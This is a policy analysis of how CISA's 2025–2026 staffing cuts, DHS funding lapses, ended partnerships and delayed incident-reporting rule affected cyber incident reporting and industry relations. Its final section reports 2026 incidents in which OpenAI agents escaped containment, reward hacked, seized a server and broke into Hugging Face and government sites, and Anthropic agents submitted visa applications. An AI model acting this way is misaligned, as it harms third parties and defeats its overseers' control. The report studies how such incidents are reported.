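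The towns with the least money are the most likely to leave, and their departure lowers the benefit for the rest, as in the earlier model of reporting. The nonprofit's independence did help the center survive when its federal money ended. Forno recommended that companies develop information-sharing networks less dependent on the government, and named the Center for Internet Security as an example. He added that these networks would be of limited use without legal protection for what members share.

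A smaller center, the Emergency Management and Response Information Sharing and Analysis Center, closed completely on June 1, 2025, after the U.S. Fire Administration said it could no longer support it. The center had sent newsletters and bulletins about physical and cyber threats to emergency services. TechTarget reports that officials said the same information was available elsewhere, but that experts doubted this. A fire department can probably manage without the newsletters for a while, but it would not know if it had missed a warning that no other source carried.

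On October 1, 2025, free MS-ISAC membership for local governments ended, CISA sent most of its staff home, and the legal protections of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act expired. A town whose systems were breached that week had fewer people to call and more reason to consult a lawyer before reporting the breach.

### How many people CISA kept at work

Funding for DHS lapsed three times in fiscal 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026) dates the lapses from October 1 to November 12, from January 31 to February 2, and from February 14 to April 30, a total of 122 days. For the other 90 days in that period, DHS had temporary funding, which requires agencies to limit hiring, training and purchases. CISA therefore had no normal funding for the first seven months of the fiscal year.

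Before a lapse in funding, each agency writes a plan estimating how many staff will keep working. Cybersecurity Dive and CyberScoop reported the figures from DHS's September 2025 plan, and CyberScoop compared them with those in the Biden administration's 2023 plan for a shutdown that Congress avoided.

| Source of the figures | Staff kept at work | All CISA staff | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 plan | 960 | 3,117 | 31% |
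| September 2025 plan | 889 | 2,540 | 35% |
| Testimony, February 2026 | 888 | 2,341 | 38% |
| Testimony, March 2026 | – | – | about 40% |

The share of staff kept at work rose mostly because the agency shrank. From 2023 to February 2026, the number of people kept at work fell by 72, while the total workforce fell by 776. Managers may have decided that CISA needs about 890 people to run its essential services, whatever its size. Or nobody may have redone the estimate, since DHS used its September 2025 plan for all three lapses without updating it.

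The totals are also less reliable than they look. The figure of 2,540 counts CISA employees at the end of May 2025, so the true October figure was probably lower. The figure of 2,341 in the February testimony is 48 below the last headcount given earlier. The Congressional Research Service found that the department's plan combined staffing data from six different dates, more than a year apart.

A mass furlough at CISA does not depend on who is president. In their 2023 plan, Biden's officials also expected to send home more than two-thirds of the agency. Much of CISA's work aims to prevent dangers that aren't yet imminent, so most of the staff who do it are not excepted from furlough. DHS as a whole planned to furlough only 8.4 percent of its employees, because most of them guard borders, screen passengers or do similar work that continues during a lapse. CISA furloughed a larger share of its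 staff than any other operational agency in the department.

### What continued and what stopped

If the ransomware had appeared at the water utility on the night of Saturday, February 14, 2026, the manager would have called CISA on the first day of the long lapse. The operations center was open, but any further help depended on which work DHS treated as excepted. The table combines testimony by Gottumukkala and Andersen with the notice DHS (2026) sent the day before the lapse.

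| Service | During the long lapse |
|---|---|
| Round-the-clock operations center | Continued |
| Response to imminent threats | Continued |
| Warnings about flaws and incidents | Continued |
| Shared security services | Continued |
| Incident response in general | Delayed |
| Binding orders to federal agencies on cyber threats | At risk of delay |
| Security assessments of infrastructure | Cancelled or delayed |
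| Exercises and training | Cancelled or delayed |
| New security guidance and strategic planning | Planned to stop |
| Work on the incident reporting rule | Paused |

Andersen testified that CISA was responding to imminent threats, but he also listed incident response among the operations that the lapse had delayed. CISA would presumably treat ransomware on a town's water pumps as a threat to life and respond to it first, while a county office that had lost personnel files might have to wait.

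Warnings held up better than the furlough figures would suggest. SecurityWeek's *CISA Navigates DHS Shutdown With Reduced Staff* (2026) listed CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers are already using, among the services that would continue. Gottumukkala testified on February 11 that CISA had added 257 flaws since Trump took office, and Andersen put the total at 292 on March 25. CISA therefore added 35 flaws in six weeks, nearly all of them weeks of shutdown. That is almost six a week, compared with an average of fewer than five over the previous year. The number of new entries also depends on what attackers do, but there is no sign here that CISA fell behind.

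Preventive work fared much worse. DHS said in its notice that prevention and preparedness are hard to connect to an imminent threat, which makes them hard to justify as excepted work. It expected the cancelled assessments and exercises to lead to "a future threat or area of weakness". Earlier lapses had halted vulnerability scans, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A utility that missed a security test in March might learn of a weakness the test would have caught only after an intruder had found it.

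Andersen told the House committee that six members of a highly technical threat hunting and incident response team had also resigned on a single day, according to The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations*. He did not say how large the team was, so it is unclear how much the resignations reduced its capacity.

Figures from another DHS agency suggest that shutdowns do lead staff to leave. At the same hearing, McNeill, the senior official at the Transportation Security Administration, said that around 1,110 airport screeners had left during the autumn shutdown, 25 percent more than in the same period of 2024. The percentage may not carry over to malware analysts, whose reasons for leaving differ from those of screeners living paycheck to paycheck, though analysts can usually find another job faster.

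### Back at work without a budget

On April 3, during the long funding lapse, Trump ordered DHS to pay all its employees from a $10 billion fund that Congress had set aside in 2025 for border security costs. CISA's furloughed staff returned to work in the week of April 13, after about two months.

Staff came back to an agency that could pay for almost nothing except salaries. Andersen told them by email that any other spending needed a legal exception, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown* (2026). Much of CISA's usual outreach was still prohibited. CISA also cancelled its summer intake of interns from a government scholarship program for cybersecurity students, so it lost some possible recruits as well as current staff because of the lapse.

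More CISA staff were at work in mid-April, but responders with salaries and no travel money could help only victims whose problems could be solved remotely. Earlier that month, CISA and other agencies had warned that hackers aligned with Iran were disrupting industrial control systems in several infrastructure sectors.

CISA remained reachable during both long lapses, but it was less able to act, and the damage grew with time. It kept its statutory mandate and its duty to protect what companies had already reported. By contrast, the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction office, whose work the administration wanted to move to CISA, had lost its permanent legal footing. Its authority had expired in December 2023, and only funding laws had extended it since, so according to the department's notice it had no authority to exist during a lapse.

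### The rule that would make companies report

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. Once CISA's rule takes effect, covered companies and public bodies will have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

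CISA published its proposed incident reporting rule on April 4, 2024 and had 18 months to finalize it. It missed that October 2025 deadline, then later targets of May and September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) and later reports. On October 1, 2026, it sent the final rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews major regulations. The rule was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and CISA had not published it by late November. Such a review normally takes up to 90 days, which in this case would end on December 30. The rule is likely to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

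Reporting under the act is therefore still voluntary at the start of December 2026, more than four and a half years after Congress decided to make it mandatory.

The shutdowns caused part of the delay. On February 13, 2026, CISA announced seven online meetings for companies to comment on the proposal, starting on March 9 with one for water, energy and related sectors. DHS funding lapsed the next day, and CISA had to cancel them all. It held the meetings from June 15 to 18 instead, with more than 1,200 participants, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). The last meeting took place 77 days later than planned.

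But lapses covered only about four months of the year between the legal deadline and the rule's arrival at the White House. Industry had objected to the proposal well before that. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists complaints that the proposal covered too many companies, would flood CISA with minor incidents, overlapped with other federal rules and demanded sensitive information from victims. Before any of the meetings had taken place, the article predicted that the feedback CISA expected at them would delay the rule past its May target. CISA cited the number of comments and said it wanted to streamline the requirements.

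Some of this delay may be useful, because a rule that produces thousands of trivial reports would make the serious ones harder to find, especially for an agency that has lost so many staff. Assuming 5 percent of the 316,000 organizations each reported one incident a year, CISA would receive 15,800 reports, or about 43 a day, enough to keep a team of analysts busy.

The rule would also change how companies can respond to a shutdown. At present, a company that hears CISA is short-staffed can wait to report or not report at all. Under the rule, it would presumably still have to report within 72 hours, even if the analysts who should read the report were not at work. The company would then have to do all the work of reporting when it was least useful.

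CISA improved the voluntary system while the rule was pending. On November 9, 2026, it introduced a more detailed reporting form that uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, so that analysts can compare reports and connect them. The water utility's report would now be easier to match with a similar one from a utility in another state, if that utility had also chosen to report.

### Where one cause hides another

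These causes overlap. CISA's October 2025 layoffs came during a shutdown that Congress had failed to prevent, but the administration chose to make them. DHS spokesperson Tricia McLaughlin told Bloomberg Government that the dismissals were part of getting the agency "back on mission". A company that got no answer from its usual CISA contact that month could not know whether that person was on furlough, gone or reassigned to another agency, as Axios reported many CISA workers were.

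When Andersen blamed the shutdown for putting meetings with partners on hold, Representative James Walkinshaw replied in March 2026 that CISA had closed advisory committees and information-sharing centers long before the shutdown, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*. The shutdown did stop the assessments and town halls, and CISA resumed the town halls after it ended. But the partnership council and free membership of MS-ISAC had ended months earlier, and a new budget did not bring them back.

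Leaders also had choices during the lapses. They paid law enforcement officers from the 2025 money early on but did not use it for CISA's staff until April. The Congressional Research Service notes that DHS may have cut back further in February than in earlier lapses, and that observers could not always tell whether a change came from the lack of money or from other orders. In one case, DHS announced it was suspending the PreCheck program for faster airport screening, then kept it running after several hours of confusion.

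How much warning users get also depends on the cause. Users had about a day's warning for CVE and none for the review board, while MS-ISAC members had roughly six months between the first cut and the end of the agreement. Funding expiry dates are public, so a utility can at least note them in advance and keep a private response firm's number as well as CISA's.

It is less clear how often a utility should expect to need that other number. The Congressional Research Service lists six lapses of more than a day since DHS opened in 2003, totaling 174 days. Lapses covered about 2 percent of days over that whole period, but 33 percent of days in fiscal 2026. The long-run figure would be the better guide if that year was an anomaly, but Congress has found DHS's budget increasingly hard to pass, and the current stopgap runs out on December 11.

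## Accounts from people who report to and rely on CISA

Most of the people who work with CISA and have spoken publicly since 2025 represent trade groups or information-sharing centers. They mainly describe cancelled meetings, slower alerts and contacts who have left. None of the accounts below comes from a named organization that reported an incident to CISA and then described the help it got, so they are better evidence about CISA's relations with industry than about its response to incidents.

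### Surveys of election officials

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, surveys local election officials every year. The 2025 results below come from Brennan Center (2025) and Axios' *Local election officials start looking to states after Trump cuts* (2025). The 2026 result comes from Norden (2026), a statement on state and local election security.

| Survey dates | Officials who answered | Question | Result |
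|---|---|---|---|
| April 15 – May 17, 2025 | 858 | Concern about federal cuts to election security services | About 60% very or somewhat concerned |
| Same | 858 | Concern about cuts to CISA | 61% concerned |
| Same | 858 | Support CISA should give, compared with 2024 | 80% said the same or more |
| January 27 – February 26, 2026 | 834 | Whether state or local government had provided extra resources to address the cuts | 75% said no |

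For its *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), the Brennan Center emailed 8,760 officials, and just under 10 percent answered. The center weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction and reported a margin of error of 3 points. That margin accounts only for random sampling error. If officials who were upset about the cuts were more likely to answer, the survey would overstate concern, and the weighting wouldn't correct for that.

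The 2025 questions were about officials' concerns and what they wanted, so an official could answer them without ever having contacted CISA. CISA had also deliberately frozen its election security work, so these officials' answers are a poor guide to what a water utility experienced. In 2026, a year after the cuts began, most of these officials had received no extra support from their state or local governments to make up for them. That result is more useful because the administration wanted states to take over some of CISA's work.

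In June 2026, House Democrats cited reports that some election administrators had become hesitant to work with federal agencies, Bhakta wrote. The reports linked this to political scrutiny of how officials run elections. If the reports are right, faster service from CISA wouldn't make these administrators less hesitant, because they are worried about what the government might do with their information.

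### Testimony to Congress

On April 29, 2026, the day before the long DHS lapse ended, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on CISA's work with the communications and technology industries. The four witnesses' written statements are published in one file, which opens with Visner (2026). Nothing in them indicates that anyone testified under oath, though knowingly misleading a committee can be a crime either way.

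Scott Algeier, who runs the Information Technology Information Sharing and Analysis Center (IT-ISAC), a group funded entirely by its member companies, gave the most detailed account of working with CISA. He told the subcommittee that most work with CISA was "at a standstill" because DHS had ended the partnership council. The councils that represent each industry had not met with their government counterparts for more than a year.

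But Algeier praised the people he dealt with. His group met with CISA's stakeholder engagement team at least once a month until the shutdown stopped the calls, and found it "always responsive". He also found CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities helpful and appreciated its alerts. Another CISA team wanted to meet his members to study how data centers and other infrastructure depend on each other, but the meetings never took place because the team was on furlough.

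Some of the problems Algeier described predated the cuts. CISA had launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to plan and act with companies. He called it a missed opportunity, partly because CISA had built it without broad industry involvement. He also said that ten information-sharing centers, including his own, had published a joint advisory on Iranian hackers, based only on public information. He thought CISA could easily have written or coordinated it.

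Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade association for telecommunications companies, was much more positive. He described a "strong and longstanding partnership" with CISA and did not complain about staffing. He introduced himself as co-chair of a joint task force with DHS on technology supply chains. Another witness, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, said the task force had expired in January and was waiting for DHS to act.

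Trade associations need the government's goodwill, so Mayer's praise is weak evidence that service was good. Algeier's criticism is more credible because he had the same reason to be polite and told the subcommittee that his group was committed to helping CISA succeed.

### Interviews with and without names

In June 2025, Cybersecurity Dive interviewed 14 representatives of the healthcare, water, energy and telecommunications industries, most of whom asked for anonymity. Those who gave their names were milder in their criticism than the anonymous ones. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the healthcare industry's information-sharing center, said that information sharing was taking "a minor hit" and that alerts from CISA and the FBI seemed to be slowing a bit. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association described delays in getting threat intelligence from CISA, which he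 attributed to its change of leadership, but said the FBI was still sharing a great deal.

An unnamed energy representative, by contrast, said there was no longer any partnership with CISA. Anonymity probably explains some of the difference, since an unnamed healthcare representative was also harsher than Weiss and Riggi, describing the partnership as in "suspended animation". Anonymity lets people either speak frankly or exaggerate without consequences. Differences between industries could also play a part, since hospitals have a well-organized center of their own.

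An unnamed water representative said that water operators had learned to contact CISA's regional advisors, many of whom had left, and now did not know whom to call. As a result, the representative said, information was reaching the government late or not at all. The utility manager in the earlier example could still have reported to CISA's round-the-clock center, but only by thinking to call it.

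The problem seems to have lasted. In spring 2026 an industry source told Axios that the cuts and uncertainty about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that state and local officials and industry leaders told a senator they had experienced "reduced responsiveness and support" from CISA. These accounts are anonymous or second-hand, but they come from different people about a year apart.

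An energy industry representative told Cybersecurity Dive that oil and gas companies would not share what their cyber working groups produced with the government until they were sure they had the old council's legal protections again. The companies may still have reported individual break-ins.

Weiss said that in an emergency he would drop everything to answer a call from someone at CISA who had worked on an incident with him, and he expected the same in return. He warned that these relationships would not survive if the people kept changing. Denise Anderson, the president of Health-ISAC, had said earlier, in Health-ISAC's *ISAC chief on CISA security rollbacks*, that the relationships were still in place. She spoke just after CISA put its election security staff on leave, before most of the later departures.

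By early 2026, complaints were coming from a wider range of people. Sources across the political spectrum who had worked with or for CISA told CyberScoop that the agency was significantly diminished, even in its core work of coordinating with industry and protecting federal networks.

### "Radio silence" and CISA's answer

In July 2025, Axios reported that some infrastructure operators had experienced "radio silence" from CISA in recent months. It was paraphrasing Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, formerly President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, who was passing on what operators had said. Daniel also appears in Cybersecurity Dive's June article, in Axios's 2026 article on AI threats, and in Cybersecurity Dive's October report on layoffs, where he said the layoffs could leave CISA "blind to certain threats". He is well placed to know, but his comments in these four articles should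 be counted as one person's account.

CISA spokesperson Marci McCarthy told Axios that the agency was strengthening its partnerships and providing useful threat intelligence. A month earlier, she had told Cybersecurity Dive that outcomes such as better response and stronger trust matter more than the number of meetings. That is a reasonable standard, but neither article includes figures from her on those outcomes. Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, later told a House hearing that collaboration with the private sector was one of CISA's strengths, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

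In October 2025, while CISA was operating under a shutdown, the technology company F5 announced that government-backed hackers had broken into its systems. F5's customers include more than 80 percent of the Fortune Global 500. According to Axios' *Government threat-sharing endangered amid major cyberattack* (2025), an unnamed industry source had received no new information-sharing emails from CISA's stakeholder engagement division since the shutdown began. After earlier incidents, the division had sent regular updates and arranged calls with top officials.

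Nick Andersen, then CISA's top cyber official, said the agency was holding calls with state and local government organizations and with other federal agencies that work with infrastructure operators. His account is compatible with the industry source's, since CISA could have been talking to governments after its emails to companies stopped. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official at the supply chain company Exiger, said his company had all the information it needed. F5 was also informing its customers directly. But Kolasky complained that the government's work with companies had become inconsistent.

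Other work continued. In 2025 CISA and the intelligence agencies were still giving industry officials with security clearances a classified briefing on the first Wednesday of each month, and one water representative called it an improvement on the earlier briefings. In July 2026 CISA also gave a briefing on a threat to water systems, according to Senator Slotkin. She wanted CISA to keep the program behind that briefing, which may have colored her account, but as a Democrat she had no obvious reason to flatter the administration.

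CISA as a whole was therefore still communicating, but an operator whose regional advisor had left and whose industry council had stopped meeting could have heard nothing for months, especially if it was too small to receive classified briefings.

### The pre-ransomware warnings

Ransomware gangs usually need time inside a network to find valuable files, and often to copy them, before they can encrypt it. In late 2022, CISA began using that time to warn victims through its Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative, which the agency has called one of its "particularly transformative initiatives".

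The process starts when a security company, an internet infrastructure operator or an intelligence agency notices signs that a gang is preparing to attack a particular network and tells CISA, which warns the network's owner. If the warning arrives in time, the owner can remove the intruder before the gang steals or encrypts anything. The victim doesn't have to report an incident first, and may not know there is one.

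| Period | Warnings sent |
|---|---|
| 2023 | More than 1,200 |
| 2024 | More than 2,100 |
| Late 2022 to August 2025, total | More than 4,300 |

Subtracting the 2023 and 2024 warnings from the total leaves roughly 1,000 for the end of 2022 and the first seven or eight months of 2025. Even if CISA sent all of those in 2025, it averaged at most about 140 a month, down from 175 in 2024. The figures are rounded, so the gap may be smaller, but the pace probably slowed. A drop in attacks is unlikely to be the reason, since IT-ISAC tracked 6,351 ransomware incidents in 2025, 78 percent more than in 2024. Better tracking may explain part of that increase.

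DeGrazia writes in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* that the warnings may have prevented an estimated $9 billion in damage. That is about $2.1 million per warning. The estimate is CISA's own, and it depends on how many of the organizations would otherwise have been attacked, which nobody can observe.

David Stern was the only CISA employee sending these warnings, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Shortly before the October 2025 shutdown, DHS ordered him to take a job in Boston with the Federal Emergency Management Agency or resign. He spent months trying to get the order withdrawn, then resigned on December 19. This account comes from unnamed people, and CISA declined to comment specifically on his departure.

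McCarthy said the program "has not stopped". One unnamed source said CISA was preparing several employees to take over Stern's work. Others doubted this would be enough, because many of the tips came from private groups of security researchers who knew and trusted him. One said the groups were reconsidering how to work with CISA.

CISA's earlier managers deserve some of the blame for letting the program depend on Stern. Having several employees run it should normally be safer, since it no longer depends on one person's health or career plans. But a tip may reveal how a researcher watches criminals, and the researcher may not want to share that with a stranger, so CISA could send fewer warnings even with more people working on them.

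A count of the warnings sent in 2026 would help show whether this happened, but CISA does not appear to have published one. Staffing records wouldn't show it, because Stern's resignation reduced CISA's workforce by only about 0.04 percent.

### What a count of incident reports could show

Records of how CISA handled reports would be stronger evidence than interviews, but there appear to be no public figures for how many voluntary incident reports CISA receives each year, how quickly it responds, or how often it refers reporters to the FBI or private firms.

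Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for some of these figures on June 16, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Warner Wants Data on CISA Workforce Cuts, Regional Operations*, he wanted regional data since January 2023 on incident response, the number of service requests received and fulfilled, and average response times, all within ten days. Two months later, House Democrats wrote that the public still knew little about how the staffing cuts had affected CISA's services, so CISA seems unlikely to have published the data.

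Even a good count of the reports in CISA's files would be hard to interpret, because it equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that victims report and the share of those reports that CISA's staff manage to record.

| Situation | Incidents | Share that victims report | Share that CISA records | Reports on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1,000 | 30% | 90% | 270 |
| Victims lose trust | 1,000 | 20% | 90% | 180 |
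| Fewer incidents | 667 | 30% | 90% | 180 |
| Fewer staff to record reports | 1,000 | 30% | 60% | 180 |
| More incidents and less trust | 1,780 | 17% | 90% | about 270 |

The number of reports could fall by a third for three very different reasons. If victims have lost trust, CISA may need to offer them better legal protection. If staff are missing calls or leaving emails unread, CISA needs to hire. If there are fewer incidents, the drop is good news.

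Officials who look only at the total number of reports can also miss a large loss of trust. In the last row, incidents rise by 78 percent, as in IT-ISAC's ransomware data, but the share that victims report falls from 30 to 17 percent, so the total hardly changes.

Telling these causes apart would require other evidence. An outside count of incidents, such as IT-ISAC's or an insurer's record of claims, would show whether attacks had become rarer. CISA's phone records would show how many callers gave up. Researchers could follow the same companies over several years and ask those that stopped reporting why they did, but companies that kept an incident secret from the government have little reason to tell a researcher about it.

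The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 keeps information that companies share voluntarily from becoming public through records requests. Congress revived the expired law temporarily in November 2025, and five months later Algeier asked the subcommittee for a long-term extension. Without one, he said, companies would almost certainly share less with CISA.

Future report counts will be hard to compare with past ones. CISA's new form of November 2026 may change what people report, and the mandatory reporting rule will probably cause a large jump when it takes effect. Since that jump would come from companies obeying the law, a better sign of their trust in CISA would be how much they volunteer beyond what the rule requires.

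### What auditors have found and what Congress has asked

In 2021, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that CISA had not assessed how effective its programs to support the communications industry were, and recommended that it do so. Montgomery told the House subcommittee in April 2026 that the recommendation was still open. Without an assessment from before the 2025 cuts, neither CISA nor its critics can show whether that support has become less effective.

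GAO also reported in 2023 that the agencies responsible for helping infrastructure industries, including CISA, lacked the money to do that work properly. The staffing cuts therefore affected a service that was already underfunded.

Montgomery went further and claimed that CISA was operating at less than half its capacity. He cited CISA's estimate that 40 percent of jobs in key mission areas were vacant, which doesn't support so large a drop.

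On August 20, 2026, five House Democrats asked GAO to examine the effects of the cuts. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts* lists four areas:

- how the size of CISA's workforce, its positions, locations and number of contractors have changed over five years
- how its programs have changed because of the staffing cuts, and what effects CISA and infrastructure operators have noticed
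- what data CISA uses to plan its workforce, and whether it matches staff to its priorities
- whether its plans for hiring and managing staff fit its current and future work

The question about effects on operators is the one most closely related to whether service got worse. GAO could answer it by interviewing trade groups, but that would produce more accounts like those above. GAO would learn more by checking when CISA answered a sample of incident reports and what help it gave.

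Greig reported the next day that GAO had confirmed receiving the request but had not yet decided whether to do the work. On September 21, three House Democrats introduced a bill that would make CISA assess its own workforce, including its ability to respond to incidents (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). Congress had already ordered a similar assessment in the fiscal 2021 defense authorization act, but Montgomery said the Biden administration had tried for three years to carry it out and failed.

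## Where reports of the 2026 AI incidents went

CISA appears to publish nothing about how it handles individual reports, but there are public accounts of whom OpenAI and Anthropic told about several AI incidents in 2026. In those incidents, AI agents run by the two companies broke into or misused other organizations' systems during testing. The accounts hardly mention CISA or the AI center, although a year earlier the White House had planned a role for both in AI incidents.

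### What the AI Action Plan asked for

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 discusses incidents in two passages, one on protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks and the other on the government's ability to respond when AI systems fail (archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

In the first passage, the White House told DHS to work with the AI center and the national cyber director to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), where infrastructure operators would exchange information about AI security threats. DHS also had to write guidance for companies on responding to such threats, and federal agencies had to tell the private sector about the AI flaws they knew of.

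In the second, the White House assigned NIST and the AI center the work on response standards. That work also covered equipment such as "fly-away kits", which responders carry to a victim's site. The plan called for changes to the CISA playbooks that federal agencies follow during an incident. The changes would require an agency's security chief to consult its chief AI officer, its privacy officials and, where appropriate, the AI center.

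None of these tasks had a deadline, and none would create an office where AI developers could report incidents. In November 2025, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called the plan an ambitious foundation but listed incident response among the capacities the government needed to build.

### What agencies did with it

NIST made the most visible progress. At its workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. Their examples of malfunction included "reward hacking", in which a model gets a good score in a way its designers didn't intend. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while attempting to reward hack.

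Slides from the same workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as formal notice to "a designated government body or authority". In May, the AI center did not have that role, and CISA had it only for incidents that counted as cyber incidents.

The ten voluntary practices of October 16 came 15 months after the plan and three months after the break-in. NIST presented them as progress on the plan's incident response task, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies asked developers to tell the center and the NSA about control incidents and, where appropriate, to inform the public as early as feasible, The Vanguard USA reported. NIST also plans a standing group where organizations can share lessons from incidents, according to MeriTalk.

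The AI-ISAC moved more slowly. Before Nick Andersen became CISA's acting director in early 2026, he told reporters that a draft memo on setting it up was going through other agencies and that there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He wanted to get the design right so that AI companies wouldn't feel they had to form a rival group later. That is a sensible reason to take time, but the companies had no such center to turn to in the meantime. An AI-ISAC would probably brief the government on its members' findings, so some incident information could reach CISA even if the center had no official reporting role.

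CISA and the Treasury opened a new channel, Gold Eagle, under the June 2026 executive order. It screens reports of software flaws, removes duplicates and passes valid ones to CISA's existing disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). A developer whose agent has found a previously unknown flaw in someone's software could report the flaw there, but Gold Eagle is not meant for reporting what the agent then did with it.

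### Four cases

The table covers two incidents from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face affair, OpenAI's later notices to other organizations, and one incident at Anthropic. "None named" means only that the available accounts of whom the company notified do not mention CISA or the AI center.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | Whom it told | CISA or AI center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
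| Agents take control of a software server inside OpenAI | June 26 – July 4, 2026 | July 5 | The software's maker, about the flaw, July 6 | None named |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face, July 20; the public, July 21 | None named |
| OpenAI agents misuse other websites, including government ones | During training and evaluations | During a wider review | Dozens of third parties, by September 25 | None named |
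| Anthropic agents submit visa applications | May – August | Late September | Authorities, by mid-October | None named |

### Two companies compare notes

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was the first to detect the intrusion. On July 16 it published an account of the break-in and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement agencies, which it did not name (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)). It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

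The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the two companies realized by talking to each other that they had been investigating the same incident.

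OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on July 21. Over the following week, it added that it was notifying the owners of other affected services directly. In the part of the technical report about its response, OpenAI mentions outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, and METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks. It also mentions working with Hugging Face and with JFrog, which makes the server software. That part of the report doesn't mention any federal agency.

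The White House was monitoring the incident by July 23, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). OpenAI had announced the incident two days earlier, so officials could have learned about it from the news.

A working federal reporting desk might have linked the two companies' incidents sooner. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) explains that CISA's new reporting form is meant to help identify related attacks. If OpenAI had reported the takeover of its own server in early July, and Hugging Face had reported its break-in by July 16, an analyst could have compared the reports before OpenAI's alert on July 19. This would have gained a few days at most. Hugging Face had already contained its intruder, although agents were still active inside OpenAI's systems.

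### The day the developer knew

The July 20 date in the table is when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident. In late May, one of its internal teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Responders traced a June 27 alert to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a server and took it offline. They told JFrog about the flaw the next day, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

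Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages.

The choice of date matters a great deal for any reporting deadline. Suppose a rule gave developers 72 hours.

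| Event that starts the clock | Report due | Compared with the first break-in at Hugging Face on July 11 |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 alert | June 30 | 11 days before |
| July 5 discovery of the server takeover | July 8 | 3 days before |
| July 20 link to Hugging Face | July 23 | 12 days after |

A rule that counted only harm to outsiders would have produced a report after the damage was done. The October practices also ask for reports of near-misses, which National Law Review describes as events that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The July 5 discovery would very likely qualify as at least a near-miss, and probably as a full control incident, because agents had taken control of a server without being instructed to.

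An early report would not necessarily have protected Hugging Face. On July 5 nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents would go there next, so a federal analyst would not have known to warn Hugging Face. The analyst could have asked OpenAI whether it was safe to restart the tests, but only with enough understanding of AI agents to raise the question. OpenAI would also have had to take the analyst seriously enough to answer.

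### Agencies as victims

OpenAI's wider review found activity on sites run by governments, universities and other institutions. By September 25 the company had notified dozens of third parties and was still notifying more as it found new cases, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. MeriTalk cites newspaper reports that the Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were affected. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, describes access to data at the SEC and the Census Bureau, which is part of Commerce, but an attempted hack at Education.

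These cases could also have reached CISA through federal agencies, which have to report their own security incidents to it. A notice from OpenAI to the Education Department might have led to a report from the department if its staff treated the event as a reportable incident. An attempted hack is more likely to qualify than an agent reading public statistics in an unusual way.

The weakness of this route is that CISA would receive separate reports from several agencies, each describing a few visits to its own site, while OpenAI held the records of all the visits. OpenAI said it generally withholds the names of affected organizations when doing so protects them. That is reasonable for a university, but it means outsiders can't tell whether several agencies had the same problem.

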